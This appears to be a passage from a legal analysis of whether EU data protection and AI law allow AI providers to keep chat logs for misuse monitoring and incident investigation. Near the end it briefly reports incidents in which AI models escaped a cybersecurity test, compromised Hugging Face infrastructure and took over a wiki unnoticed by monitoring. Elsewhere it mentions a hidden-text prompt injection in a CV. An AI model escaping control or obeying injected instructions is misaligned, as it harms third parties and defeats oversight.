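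Objections matter less in incident investigations, because once a user has suffered harm and may sue, the provider can usually keep the record of the session for legal claims.

### What the rules for online platforms add

The best official support for voluntary monitoring is Article 7 of the DSA, under which a platform does not lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content on its own initiative. Such a search still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. According to an article on Mondaq, the EDPB reasoned in its 2025 draft that legal obligation does not apply because no law requires the search, and that legitimate interests is the most appropriate basis, subject to the usual three-step test.

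The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), dates from 17 September. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, which drew 33 responses, the Board confirmed that legitimate interests can support these voluntary searches. It added a paragraph on the legal basis and acknowledged that platforms often need personal data to detect illegal content. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) had welcomed the draft's emphasis on automated moderation's error rates and wanted the Board to stress that compliance with the DSA does not make processing lawful under the GDPR.

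An AI provider can fairly cite these guidelines to show that private companies may look for illegal activity without being ordered to, but they are less helpful on several points that matter for a private chat.

The guidelines concern illegal content, but providers' rules also forbid many legal uses. A request for help with a phishing email may break a provider's terms well before anyone has committed an offence. Much of the DSA also deals with material that users spread to others and that causes harm when people see it, whereas most chats reach only the user. It is also uncertain how far a chatbot counts as an intermediary under the DSA, since it writes half of the conversation.

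Private messages between people may be a closer comparison, and EU law has been stricter about those. The ePrivacy Directive protects their confidentiality, and in 2021 the EU passed a temporary law so that messaging services could continue to scan them voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. A chat with a machine probably doesn't count as a message between people under the directive, but a user who writes about his mother-in-law may well feel that it's just as private.

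Perhaps the most important difference is why the text exists. A platform searches posts that it already hosts because users put them there, and consumer chatbots similarly store chats so that users can return to them. When a business customer has chosen zero retention, the provider would have to start storing conversations before it could search them. Accepting a search of existing content does not mean accepting a new archive built for the search.

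### When a processor becomes a controller

When the AI provider processes the specialists' letters, it is the clinic's processor and may act only on the clinic's documented instructions. If it decides for itself why and how to process the data, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

Misuse monitoring complicates this division. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on controllers and processors reserve decisions about certain "essential means" for the controller, including which data to process, for how long, and who gets access. Anthropic decided all of these for its own reasons when it set its 30-day rule, even where a contract had promised zero retention, so it seems to have acted as a controller.

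A provider could reply that processors often sell standard services, and that the EDPB treats a customer's approval of a ready-made service as an instruction if the customer has read a detailed description of it. This argument is convincing for a scan that protects the customer, for instance from a thief using its API key. It is much less convincing for a scan that checks whether the customer itself is committing crimes, because hardly any company would instruct its supplier to investigate it and close its account. EDRi welcomed the recognition in the draft DSA guidelines that intermediaries become controllers when they process personal data to moderate users' content.

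If the provider is a controller for its misuse log, several things follow for the clinic's patient:

- The provider needs its own legal basis and has to work through the three conditions again with the patient in mind, who has probably never heard of the company.
- The clinic needs a legal basis for letting the provider use the letters for this further purpose, and medical secrecy may stand in the way.
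- Under Article 14 the provider must inform the patient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In practice the clinic's privacy notice would have to do it.
- The patient can object to the provider directly, as well as complaining to the clinic.

Customer-held logs avoid part of this problem because the log belongs to the clinic, and a scan on the clinic's behalf can remain processor work. But under OpenAI's design, OpenAI receives a category and severity and decides for its own purposes whether to suspend the account. If the alert relates to an identifiable person, OpenAI is probably a controller for the alert. An alert about a large bank's account may not identify anyone, but one about a clinic with ten employees easily could.

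The roles are often clearer in incident investigation. When the clinic asks why a summary left out a drug allergy, the provider examines the session on the clinic's instructions. If the provider then keeps the session to improve its next model, it is again pursuing its own purpose.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write some of this into the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a new Article 88c. Under this article, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to certain conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Most of the public debate has been about training, but "operate" could well include checks for misuse. The Commission also proposed excluding pseudonymised data from the definition of personal data for a company that has no means of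 identifying the person.

Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that Article 88c came with an unconditional right to object. This is a sensible safeguard for training, but applied to a misuse log, it would have let scammers have their data removed on request.

The member states then rewrote the text several times in the Council:

- **February.** The first compromise removed the new definition of personal data, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*.
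- **April.** The second compromise rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* took this to be final.
- **May.** Much of the article's substance returned in a recital, which says that AI processing "may be regarded as" serving a legitimate interest. Barczentewicz notes that the unconditional right to object had gone, leaving the ordinary balancing test.
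- **September.** A leaked draft from the Irish Presidency put the rule back among the binding articles as Article 88bis, as the teachers' federation behind ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) reported in protest.
- **October.** On the 21st the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes Article 88bis.

The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that Article 88bis would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, and that its references to existing safeguards add nothing because those apply anyway. Cornelißen points out in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test remains. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the wording, though noyb has a point about the safeguards. If Cornelißen is right, the article would mainly help a provider name a legitimate interest, which is the easiest of the three conditions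 to meet for misuse monitoring. The provider would still have to justify keeping conversations for 30 days and in readable form.

The Council also wants to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the regulator, and to require a report only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk. Investigators would have an extra day to find out what the chatbot sent and to whom.

None of this is law as of December 2026. Kitson (2026) reported on 26 November, in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen. It can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

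## Whether sensitive and criminal-offence data can be kept

A provider that passes the legitimate interests test satisfies Article 6, but chat logs also contain special category data and criminal-offence data, for which that is not enough. To keep special category data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, the provider also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, and legitimate interest is not among them. Article 10 restricts data about criminal offences, which may include the provider's own misuse flags. None of the Article 9 exceptions fits a readable log of all users' conversations well, though some fit a single conversation after an incident.

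### One sensitive sentence in a large log

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that the ban in Article 9 applies whatever the controller is trying to find out, whether or not the information is correct, and whether it concerns the user or somebody else. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying that it is only looking for malware. If a user wrongly tells a chatbot that his mother-in-law has cancer, the provider holds health data about her.

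The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies. A month of consumer chats contains millions of sensitive items. On this reading, the provider needs an exception for the entire log, including the ordinary data.

The passage on mixed data is a preliminary remark and does not appear in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces in full. Read literally, the passage would also cover email hosts and cloud storage companies, which hold sensitive data about nearly everyone. Regulators may therefore apply it with some restraint, but a provider can't rely on that. Ireland's Data Protection Commission told companies in December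 2026 that they may not train AI on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Its statement concerned only training, but the ban in Article 9 applies equally to storage for monitoring.

### What a log reveals indirectly

Article 9 can apply to data that reveals an illness or a religion only indirectly. The leading case is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that allows such deductions is processing of special category data. It applied the same broad reading to health data, even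 though the GDPR's wording there is data "concerning" health, not "revealing" it.

The CJEU set a limit in *NADA Austria and Others* (2026), a case about four athletes whose doping bans Austrian bodies had published or were about to publish. In principle, a report that someone broke anti-doping rules is not health data, and even the name of the banned substance generally reveals too little to make it so. Such a report can become health data when combined with other information, for instance that the athlete took the substance for a particular medical condition without applying for permission.

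Chat logs also contain a lot of information unrelated to misuse. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller could come from a nursing student, but if the same account asked last week how to live with one kidney, the user may be asking about their own health. A provider that links requests over time to find attackers also makes it easier to infer such health information about everyone else.

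Safety signals can be sensitive too. If a classifier marks an account "self-harm, high severity", the provider has recorded something about the user's mental health, even if it then deletes the conversation. A "cyber misuse, medium severity" flag normally reveals nothing about the user's mental health. Keeping scores instead of text therefore reduces the sensitive data a provider holds but doesn't always eliminate it.

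### The exceptions a provider might invoke

**Explicit consent**, under Article 9(2)(a), has all the weaknesses of ordinary consent, and must also be given expressly and for a specified purpose. Someone who types in symptoms to get an answer has not agreed that the provider may keep them to monitor for misuse. The Court held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that users can validly consent to processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, which the company must prove.

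Article 9(2)(e) covers data that people have **manifestly made public** themselves. The CJEU interprets this strictly, requiring that the person chose, for example through settings they fully understood, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. An ordinary chat falls well short of this test. A user who publishes a chat through a clearly labelled share link might meet it, but only for the data about themselves. Disclosing something elsewhere also does not make a user's chats about it public. According to *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, a commentary on a later case, someone who mentions their sexual orientation in a live-streamed panel discussion does not release all other data about it. For example, an openly gay politician's chats about his marriage remain protected.

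The exception for **legal claims**, in Article 9(2)(f), is more useful. If the man with the headaches may sue over the forwarded message, the provider can keep that session, including the lines about his wife. It can probably do the same when a banned user disputes the ban. The exception works quite well for investigating an incident that has already happened, but most conversations in the log will never lead to a claim. A remote possibility of a lawsuit can't be enough to justify keeping them, because that would let any company keep any sensitive data about anyone.

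That leaves **substantial public interest**, under Article 9(2)(g). Stopping someone from making a biological weapon surely qualifies, but the permission must come from EU or member state law, not from a company's usage policy. As the CJEU repeated in the doping case, that law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and provide suitable and specific safeguards. Austria had an act specifying what the anti-doping bodies were to publish and which athletes to exempt, but the Court still required that those bodies be able to weigh individual cases before publishing.

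A law authorising misuse logs might have to define the kinds of misuse, limit access and set a retention period. The Digital Services Act's rule on voluntary searches does nothing like this. (The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal contains an exception for stray sensitive data in AI systems, but it is not yet law.)

A business customer's exception doesn't cover an AI provider that keeps data for its own purposes. For example, a clinic may process diagnoses under Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical care by people bound to secrecy. If the AI provider keeps the specialists' letters as a controller to check for misuse of its model, it is not providing medical care, so it needs its own exception.

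### Can providers borrow the leniency shown to search engines?

The Court made a concession for search engines in *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), where people wanted Google to stop listing certain pages in results for their names. A search engine cannot examine every page on the web beforehand, so the Court held that Articles 9 and 10 bind its operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks it to.

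In its July 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB cautiously extended this reasoning to companies that scrape the web to train AI. The extension covers only "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning data the company does not want but collects despite measures to exclude it. The draft sets four conditions and requires a case-by-case analysis. The right-hand column applies the conditions to a log of all consumer chats and is not the EDPB's view.

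| Condition in the draft | A log of all chats |
|---|---|
| The processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's | Hardly. A search engine points to pages that others have published, and a provider stores what people wrote in private |
| Any sensitive data are incidental and residual | Doubtful. The provider may not want them, but it knows that people discuss their health, and a self-harm classifier looks for it |
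| The company cannot easily tell whether sensitive data are present, and so cannot prevent their collection | Partly. Deductions are hard to foresee, but a program that can recognise a phishing email can recognise a list of symptoms |
| The company takes measures within its powers to prevent dissemination | Possibly, through strict limits on access |

The measures the EDPB expects are also hard to combine with misuse monitoring, because a provider that stores every conversation for 30 days also stores any sensitive data in them. Developers must filter out sensitive data before collection where they can, delete whatever the filter misses immediately or as soon as they identify it, and delete more when someone makes a plausible request.

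The provider could instead discard conversations that are plainly medical and have low misuse scores, which would protect the man with the headaches. But attackers would soon learn to include health details in their requests for malware. The provider could keep such mixed requests for longer, but it would then need an exception to keep the health data in them.

The draft covers only data scraped from outside an organisation. It excludes an organisation's own data, which it says are still subject to other data protection rules. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

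The case for leniency is weaker for logs than for trained models, because a provider can easily delete a log entry. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a critique of the draft, notes the EDPB's admission that developers cannot currently make a model unlearn something easily. The test depends on what lies within a company's powers. A provider has far more control over its own database than Google has over the web, so a regulator can expect more of it.

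The reasoning therefore does not extend to a log of everything. It could help a provider that had first filtered its logs thoroughly and was left with a small remainder, if a regulator applied it despite how little a chatbot resembles a search engine.

### When a flag is data about a crime

Under Article 10, a company may process data relating to criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or when EU or member state law authorises the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. An AI provider has no official authority over its users, so it needs such a law.

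It is not entirely clear when a suspicion counts as offence data. In *GC and Others* the Court treated information about an investigation and trial as offence data even without a conviction. That case concerned official proceedings, whereas a classifier's flag is only a company's guess. *What is criminal offence data?*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), goes further and includes suspicions and allegations, along with any personal data specifically used to learn about someone's criminal behaviour. British guidance does not bind EU regulators, but the UK's version of the rule, *Article 10 Processing of personal data relating to criminal convictions and offences* (2020), is nearly identical, apart from referring to domestic law. On the ICO's reading, a flag labelled "suspected fraud" is offence data once the provider links it to a person.

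A flag that says "breached the usage policy" is probably different. The closest authority is again the doping case. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought Article 10 applied because publishing a suspension is punitive in a way similar to a criminal record. The Court disagreed because anti-doping rules apply only to a particular group, athletes, and resemble disciplinary rules, according to the CJEU's press release, *The online publication of the names of professional athletes who have infringed* (2026). A chatbot's usage policy likewise applies only to its users, and the usual penalty is the loss of an account.

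The analogy with athletes is limited because they are a small profession with a code of conduct, while a chatbot's terms may apply to hundreds of millions of people. Those terms also combine the provider's own rules, such as a ban on sexual role play, with bans on conduct that is a crime everywhere, such as extortion. A provider cannot avoid Article 10 just by choosing a milder label. In 2021 the Court classed Latvian drivers' penalty points as offence data, even though Latvia treats the violations as administrative. If reviewers know that "policy violation 12" means fraud, a regulator will probably treat that label as an allegation of fraud.

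The wording of these records still matters. A reviewer can check a record that a user "sent 400 near-identical prompts in an hour". Calling the user a "cybercriminal" adds a conclusion that the provider may be unable to prove and that could do serious harm if it leaked.

National laws differ in what they authorise. The ICO's *Criminal offence data* explains that, in the UK, a company without official authority must meet a condition in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 to process criminal-offence data. One condition covers processing that is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, where asking for consent would defeat that purpose. A British provider could plausibly use it to keep a flag on a suspected fraudster. The same condition can lift the ban on processing special category data if the processing also serves a substantial public interest. Article 9(2)(g) calls for this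 kind of statutory permission.

Even so, the condition applies only if the processing is necessary, and a provider would find it much harder to show that it needs everyone's conversations than that it needs the suspect's. In the EU, the provider must find a comparable rule in EU or national law. National rules can differ, which makes it harder for a company to run a single log for the whole continent.

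### A question about poisons

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner has had kidney disease for two years, lists his tablets, and asks which poisons would cause similar symptoms. She may be planning a murder, writing a crime novel, or afraid that one of his relatives is poisoning him.

The text is personal data about the user and her partner, and health data about the partner, so the provider needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception to store it. No exception clearly applies before someone flags the conversation. The exception for legal claims probably applies once the provider has suspended the user's account and she disputes the suspension, and a national law on detecting unlawful acts might apply earlier. On the ICO's broad reading, the text becomes offence data when a reviewer uses it to work out whether she is planning a crime, even though it accuses nobody of one.

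The rules for the flag depend on its wording. "Violence policy, high severity" is probably neither health data nor offence data, although a regulator might disagree if the provider uses that category only for suspected crimes. "Suspected attempted poisoning" very likely falls under Article 10. A self-harm flag indicating that the user wants to poison herself is health data about her.

A free-text note such as "partner has kidney disease, user asks about poisons" copies the partner's health data into the flag, which may be kept longer than the conversation. Using a short code instead of a note avoids copying that data.

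The partner has neither consented nor made his data public, and he probably doesn't know that the message exists. Her consent cannot cover his data. The exception for vital interests in Article 9(2)(c) applies only if he is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and the provider cannot tell whether he is. The ICO warns controllers to take particular care with information about victims, which is likely to be sensitive.

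Suppose a provider flags a user's message because it suggests she is planning to poison a man. If she is, he would surely want the provider to keep the message. That is a good argument for a law that says when providers may keep such conversations, but it doesn't give them an exception in the meantime. If a reviewer establishes that she is writing a novel, the provider should delete the text and withdraw the flag, because a mistaken allegation of attempted poisoning is still criminal-offence data.

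## Whether AI law requires the logs

A legal duty to keep logs would let a provider rely on legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR and skip the balancing test. Users could no longer object under Article 21, and the provider could refuse under Article 17(3)(b) to erase whatever the duty covers, though Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data would still apply. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does require logs, but mostly from companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring. Those logs can contain far less than a store of conversations.

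### Which systems need an event log

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and remote biometric identification. The Commission adds that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A general chatbot that answers questions about headaches is not among these examples, even though people may tell it more than they would tell a recruiter. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose for which the provider offers it, not on how private the conversations are.

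A general-purpose model can still be part of a high-risk system. Suppose a software firm sells a bank a CV-screening tool that sends each application to an AI company's model through an API. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) conclude that the firm selling the tool must ensure that it complies with the AI Act. The AI company has that duty only if it sells the high-risk tool itself. If the bank's staff instead turn an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, Article 25 of the AI Act makes the bank the provider.

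OpenAI or Anthropic therefore can't use the logging rules to justify keeping its own misuse log of the bank's traffic, because in both cases the duty falls on someone else.

### What the log has to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes in the system, or to helping the provider monitor it after release or the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the bank) monitor its operation. Article 12 does not mention prompts or conversations.

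An entry for the CV tool might consist of the time, the model version, an application number, a score of 41, and a note that a recruiter overrode the score seven minutes later. The entry is personal data because the application number can be linked to an applicant, but it does not contain the CV.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. Since the article expressly requires input data here, and only for matches, it would be odd to read the general rule as requiring every word that users type into a less intrusive system.

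However, a minimal log may be of little use with a language model. If an applicant uses hidden white text to tell the model to award full marks, the log will show only a high score. A provider could fairly argue that the hidden text is relevant to identifying a risk. It could address this by recording more detail when something unusual happens and linking each entry to the CV the bank already has on file, without copying every application into the log. The technical standards that should settle such details are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the rules.

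### Can data protection law shorten the six months?

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, as far as they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both make an exception where EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. It is unclear how much this exception changes.

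On one reading, the exception lets data protection law shorten the six months. It comes directly after the minimum period, so it most naturally qualifies that period. Article 19 also begins the same sentence with the words "without prejudice to applicable Union or national law", which already preserve the GDPR's rules on how to store data, so the exception must add something. Article 2(7), which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reworded, also supports this reading. It provides that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two articles on correcting bias and on supervised testing. On this reading, if the bank could show that it needs the entries on rejected applicants for only three months, the storage limitation principle would require it to delete them after three.

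On the other reading, data protection law governs only how companies keep the logs. The GDPR contains no general number of days that could replace six months. It allows personal data to be kept for as long as the purpose requires, and the legislators have decided how long that is for event logs. The GDPR also makes exceptions for legal duties, for instance to the right to erasure. If every company could override the minimum with its own assessment of what is necessary, the minimum would have little effect. An authority investigating discriminatory hiring might find that the companies with the most to hide had chosen the shortest periods.

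The view that the six-month period normally applies seems better, because a broad principle like storage limitation hardly "provides otherwise" about a specific period. The exception could still apply if a member state set an earlier deletion date under Article 88 of the GDPR, which allows national rules on employees' and applicants' data. It might also apply if a data protection authority ordered deletion in a particular case.

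The choice between the readings matters less if the log records little. A company worried about holding a sensitive detail for six months can often avoid recording it, and data minimisation clearly applies to that decision. On either reading, the company needs a reason for each month it keeps the log beyond the first six.

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, says the tensions between the two laws arise because the AI Act regulates product safety and the GDPR protects a fundamental right. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that the required logs may make it harder for people to use their rights of access, correction, erasure and objection. The rejected applicant, for example, could still ask for a copy of the entry but probably couldn't have it erased during the six months.

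The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) announced in January that they would come later in the year. In June, Roccia (2026) reported in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. An EDPB official said the topics would include transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, but did not mention log retention. No draft appears to have come out by early December 2026.

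### Monitoring and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, in proportion to the risk. For the CV tool, this could mean comparing scores between groups of applicants, counting how often recruiters override the scores, and following up on complaints. A provider can do most of this without storing full applications a second time.

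Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this definition leaves out near misses. Incident investigators would want to study those too.

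The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has to meet these outer limits, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Read strictly, that restriction covers the system and not the log. But a provider that learned of a death and let the session be deleted on schedule a week later could hardly claim to have investigated properly. Article 73 still does not require providers to record every user's full session in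 advance.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to its announcement (*AI Act*, 2025). Companies could comment until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025). The guidance still seems to be a draft.

### When the rules apply

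The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act postponed the logging rules but not the articles on monitoring and incident reports. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, gives the new dates.

| Rules | Systems or models | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs and six-month retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
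| The same rules | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | High-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Serious incidents (Article 55) | The most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The date for Articles 72 and 73 is misleading because the amendments also postponed most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Until December 2027, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems therefore arguably applies to no systems.

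A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the logging rules apply has to comply with them only if it later changes the design significantly. A vendor could launch a CV tool in autumn 2027, leave the design unchanged and never have to add an event log. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

### The most capable models

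Article 55 of the AI Act applies directly to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the central duty to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. Article 55 does not require an interaction log or set a retention period.

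The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives examples of ways to monitor a model after release. Its safety and security chapter lists user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and "privacy-preserving" logging of inputs and outputs. A company can choose among these, so it can follow the Code without keeping a month of readable chats.

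The Code is more demanding once a serious incident has happened. The company should document, to the best of its knowledge, the chain of events, the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed, with redactions where other EU law requires them. The deadlines resemble those in Article 73, with an extra limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The company should keep this documentation for at least five years, subject to other EU law. This period does not apply to the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

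The Code is voluntary, and a recital of the 2026 amendments describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Signing it helps a company show that it complies with Article 55, but doesn't create a legal obligation for the company under the GDPR.

Recent incidents have exposed a gap in Article 55. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may fall outside the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives one reason to doubt that the rules apply. Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal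 research model it had never released.

The wiki case shows that a reporting duty achieves little if nobody notices the incident. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site, which existing monitoring had missed. This might justify more logging, but it could equally mean that nobody was examining the existing logs. *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Commission officials said after the first incidents that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The officials' remarks put pressure on the companies but do not oblige them to store customers' conversations. In the Hugging Face case, the most useful records would be those of OpenAI's own test, which would contain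 few private conversations.

### Two newer rules that reach ordinary chatbots

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not meant for this but could foreseeably and repeatedly be used for it, the provider may offer it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent such images and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from others.

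This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring misuse monitoring of an ordinary chatbot. A recital lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards, but also states that providers should comply fully with data protection law when they follow up misuse. Providers can check most images as the model generates them, without building an archive. To correct misuse, they may need to record which account made a banned image and how it got past the filter, but they would not need to store unrelated conversations, such as one about headaches.

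The European Union's amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order a company to retain all data and documents the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The power covers most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so it can apply to ChatGPT and Claude even though they are not generally high-risk. A company that receives such an order must keep the data, which may include chats, but a company cannot rely on the possibility of an order to justify keeping data. The AI Office may use information collected under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act.

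### How far legal obligation can justify a log

A legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) need not mention personal data or list the files to keep. In its guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EDPB accepts that the broad duty to protect minors on online platforms can provide a legal basis, provided the controller demonstrates that its processing is necessary and proportionate. But the EDPB says that platforms should not rely on this duty alone to estimate users' ages and store the results permanently. By analogy, a provider may do what a duty under the AI Act requires, but it may not treat every useful record as compulsory.

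Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company should be able to rely on legal obligation as its legal basis for keeping the event log for at least six months, provided that it records only what Article 12 of the AI Act requires. A company that starts such a log voluntarily in 2026 needs another legal basis until then.

For the most capable models, legal obligation can cover documenting a serious incident, including the prompts and outputs needed to explain it. It can probably also cover some checking beforehand, because a company that never looks for incidents cannot keep track of them. It is a weak basis for keeping a readable copy of every conversation. Article 55 leaves the method to the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic can do at least some monitoring without such a copy in the systems they now offer business customers. A provider that wants a 30-day log of consumer chats therefore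 has to rely on legitimate interests.

Article 55 is also a poor basis for investigating smaller incidents, such as the forwarded headache message. The GDPR's duty to document data breaches already covers that session, whether or not the incident was "serious" under the AI Act.

### Why the fear of being sued is not a duty

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) gives providers another reason to keep records. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and loss of data.

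Suppose the man with the headaches claims that a chatbot told him to take a dangerous dose. If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the provider can rebut the presumption. The provider might also want the chat for its own defence, since the chat could show that the chatbot had told him to see a doctor. He has three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. He must also normally sue within ten years of the product going on the market. A log kept for only 30 days would usually be gone by the time he sued.

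But the disclosure rule covers only evidence the provider already has and does not require it to record anything. A provider that routinely deleted the chat before it had any reason to expect a claim has nothing left to disclose. It would be in a much worse position if it deleted the chat after receiving a lawyer's letter. The Directive also leaves the GDPR in force. Because a provider may choose to keep less and accept a greater risk of losing a case, the disclosure rule does not create a legal obligation to keep logs under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR.

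A provider's wish to defend itself against lawsuits is a legitimate interest, not a legal obligation. If it counted as a legal obligation, the ten-year limit could justify keeping every user's chats for ten years.

The Directive is more closely connected with logging for high-risk systems. Under one of its recitals, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the means of logging its operation that EU or national law requires. From December 2027, the maker of a CV tool without an event log could therefore face both regulatory action and a disadvantage in a liability case. The presumption does not apply to an ordinary chatbot without an event log, because Article 12 does not require one.

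## Whether pseudonymised or encrypted logs satisfy the duty

A provider that relies on legitimate interests for a 30-day log can strengthen its case by hiding whose conversations the log contains. Article 25 gives pseudonymisation as its example of a suitable measure, and software can count jailbreak attempts per account without using the account holder's name. But people describe themselves in what they type, so a log without account names often still identifies them.

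### Pseudonymisation, encryption and anonymisation

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information. The controller must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. For a chat log, the additional information could be a table that matches codes with account names, or the secret key used to generate the codes.

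Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. If a user tells an AI system about his headaches, a thief who steals the encrypted log without the key cannot read about them. In a pseudonymised log, a reviewer can read about the headaches but should not be able to tell who has them. A provider can use both methods to protect logs from theft while letting reviewers read the text they need.

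Data are anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only when nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Deleting the key that links pseudonyms to users does not guarantee this. If a user has named his employer and described his wife's family in the logged conversation, a reader may be able to identify him without the key.

### What the EDPB expects

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) say that the legal definition of pseudonymisation covers the whole record. Replacing a name with a code is therefore not enough if the rest of the record identifies the person. The GDPR has no general requirement that controllers pseudonymise data, but the EDPB thinks they may need to do so to comply with Article 25.

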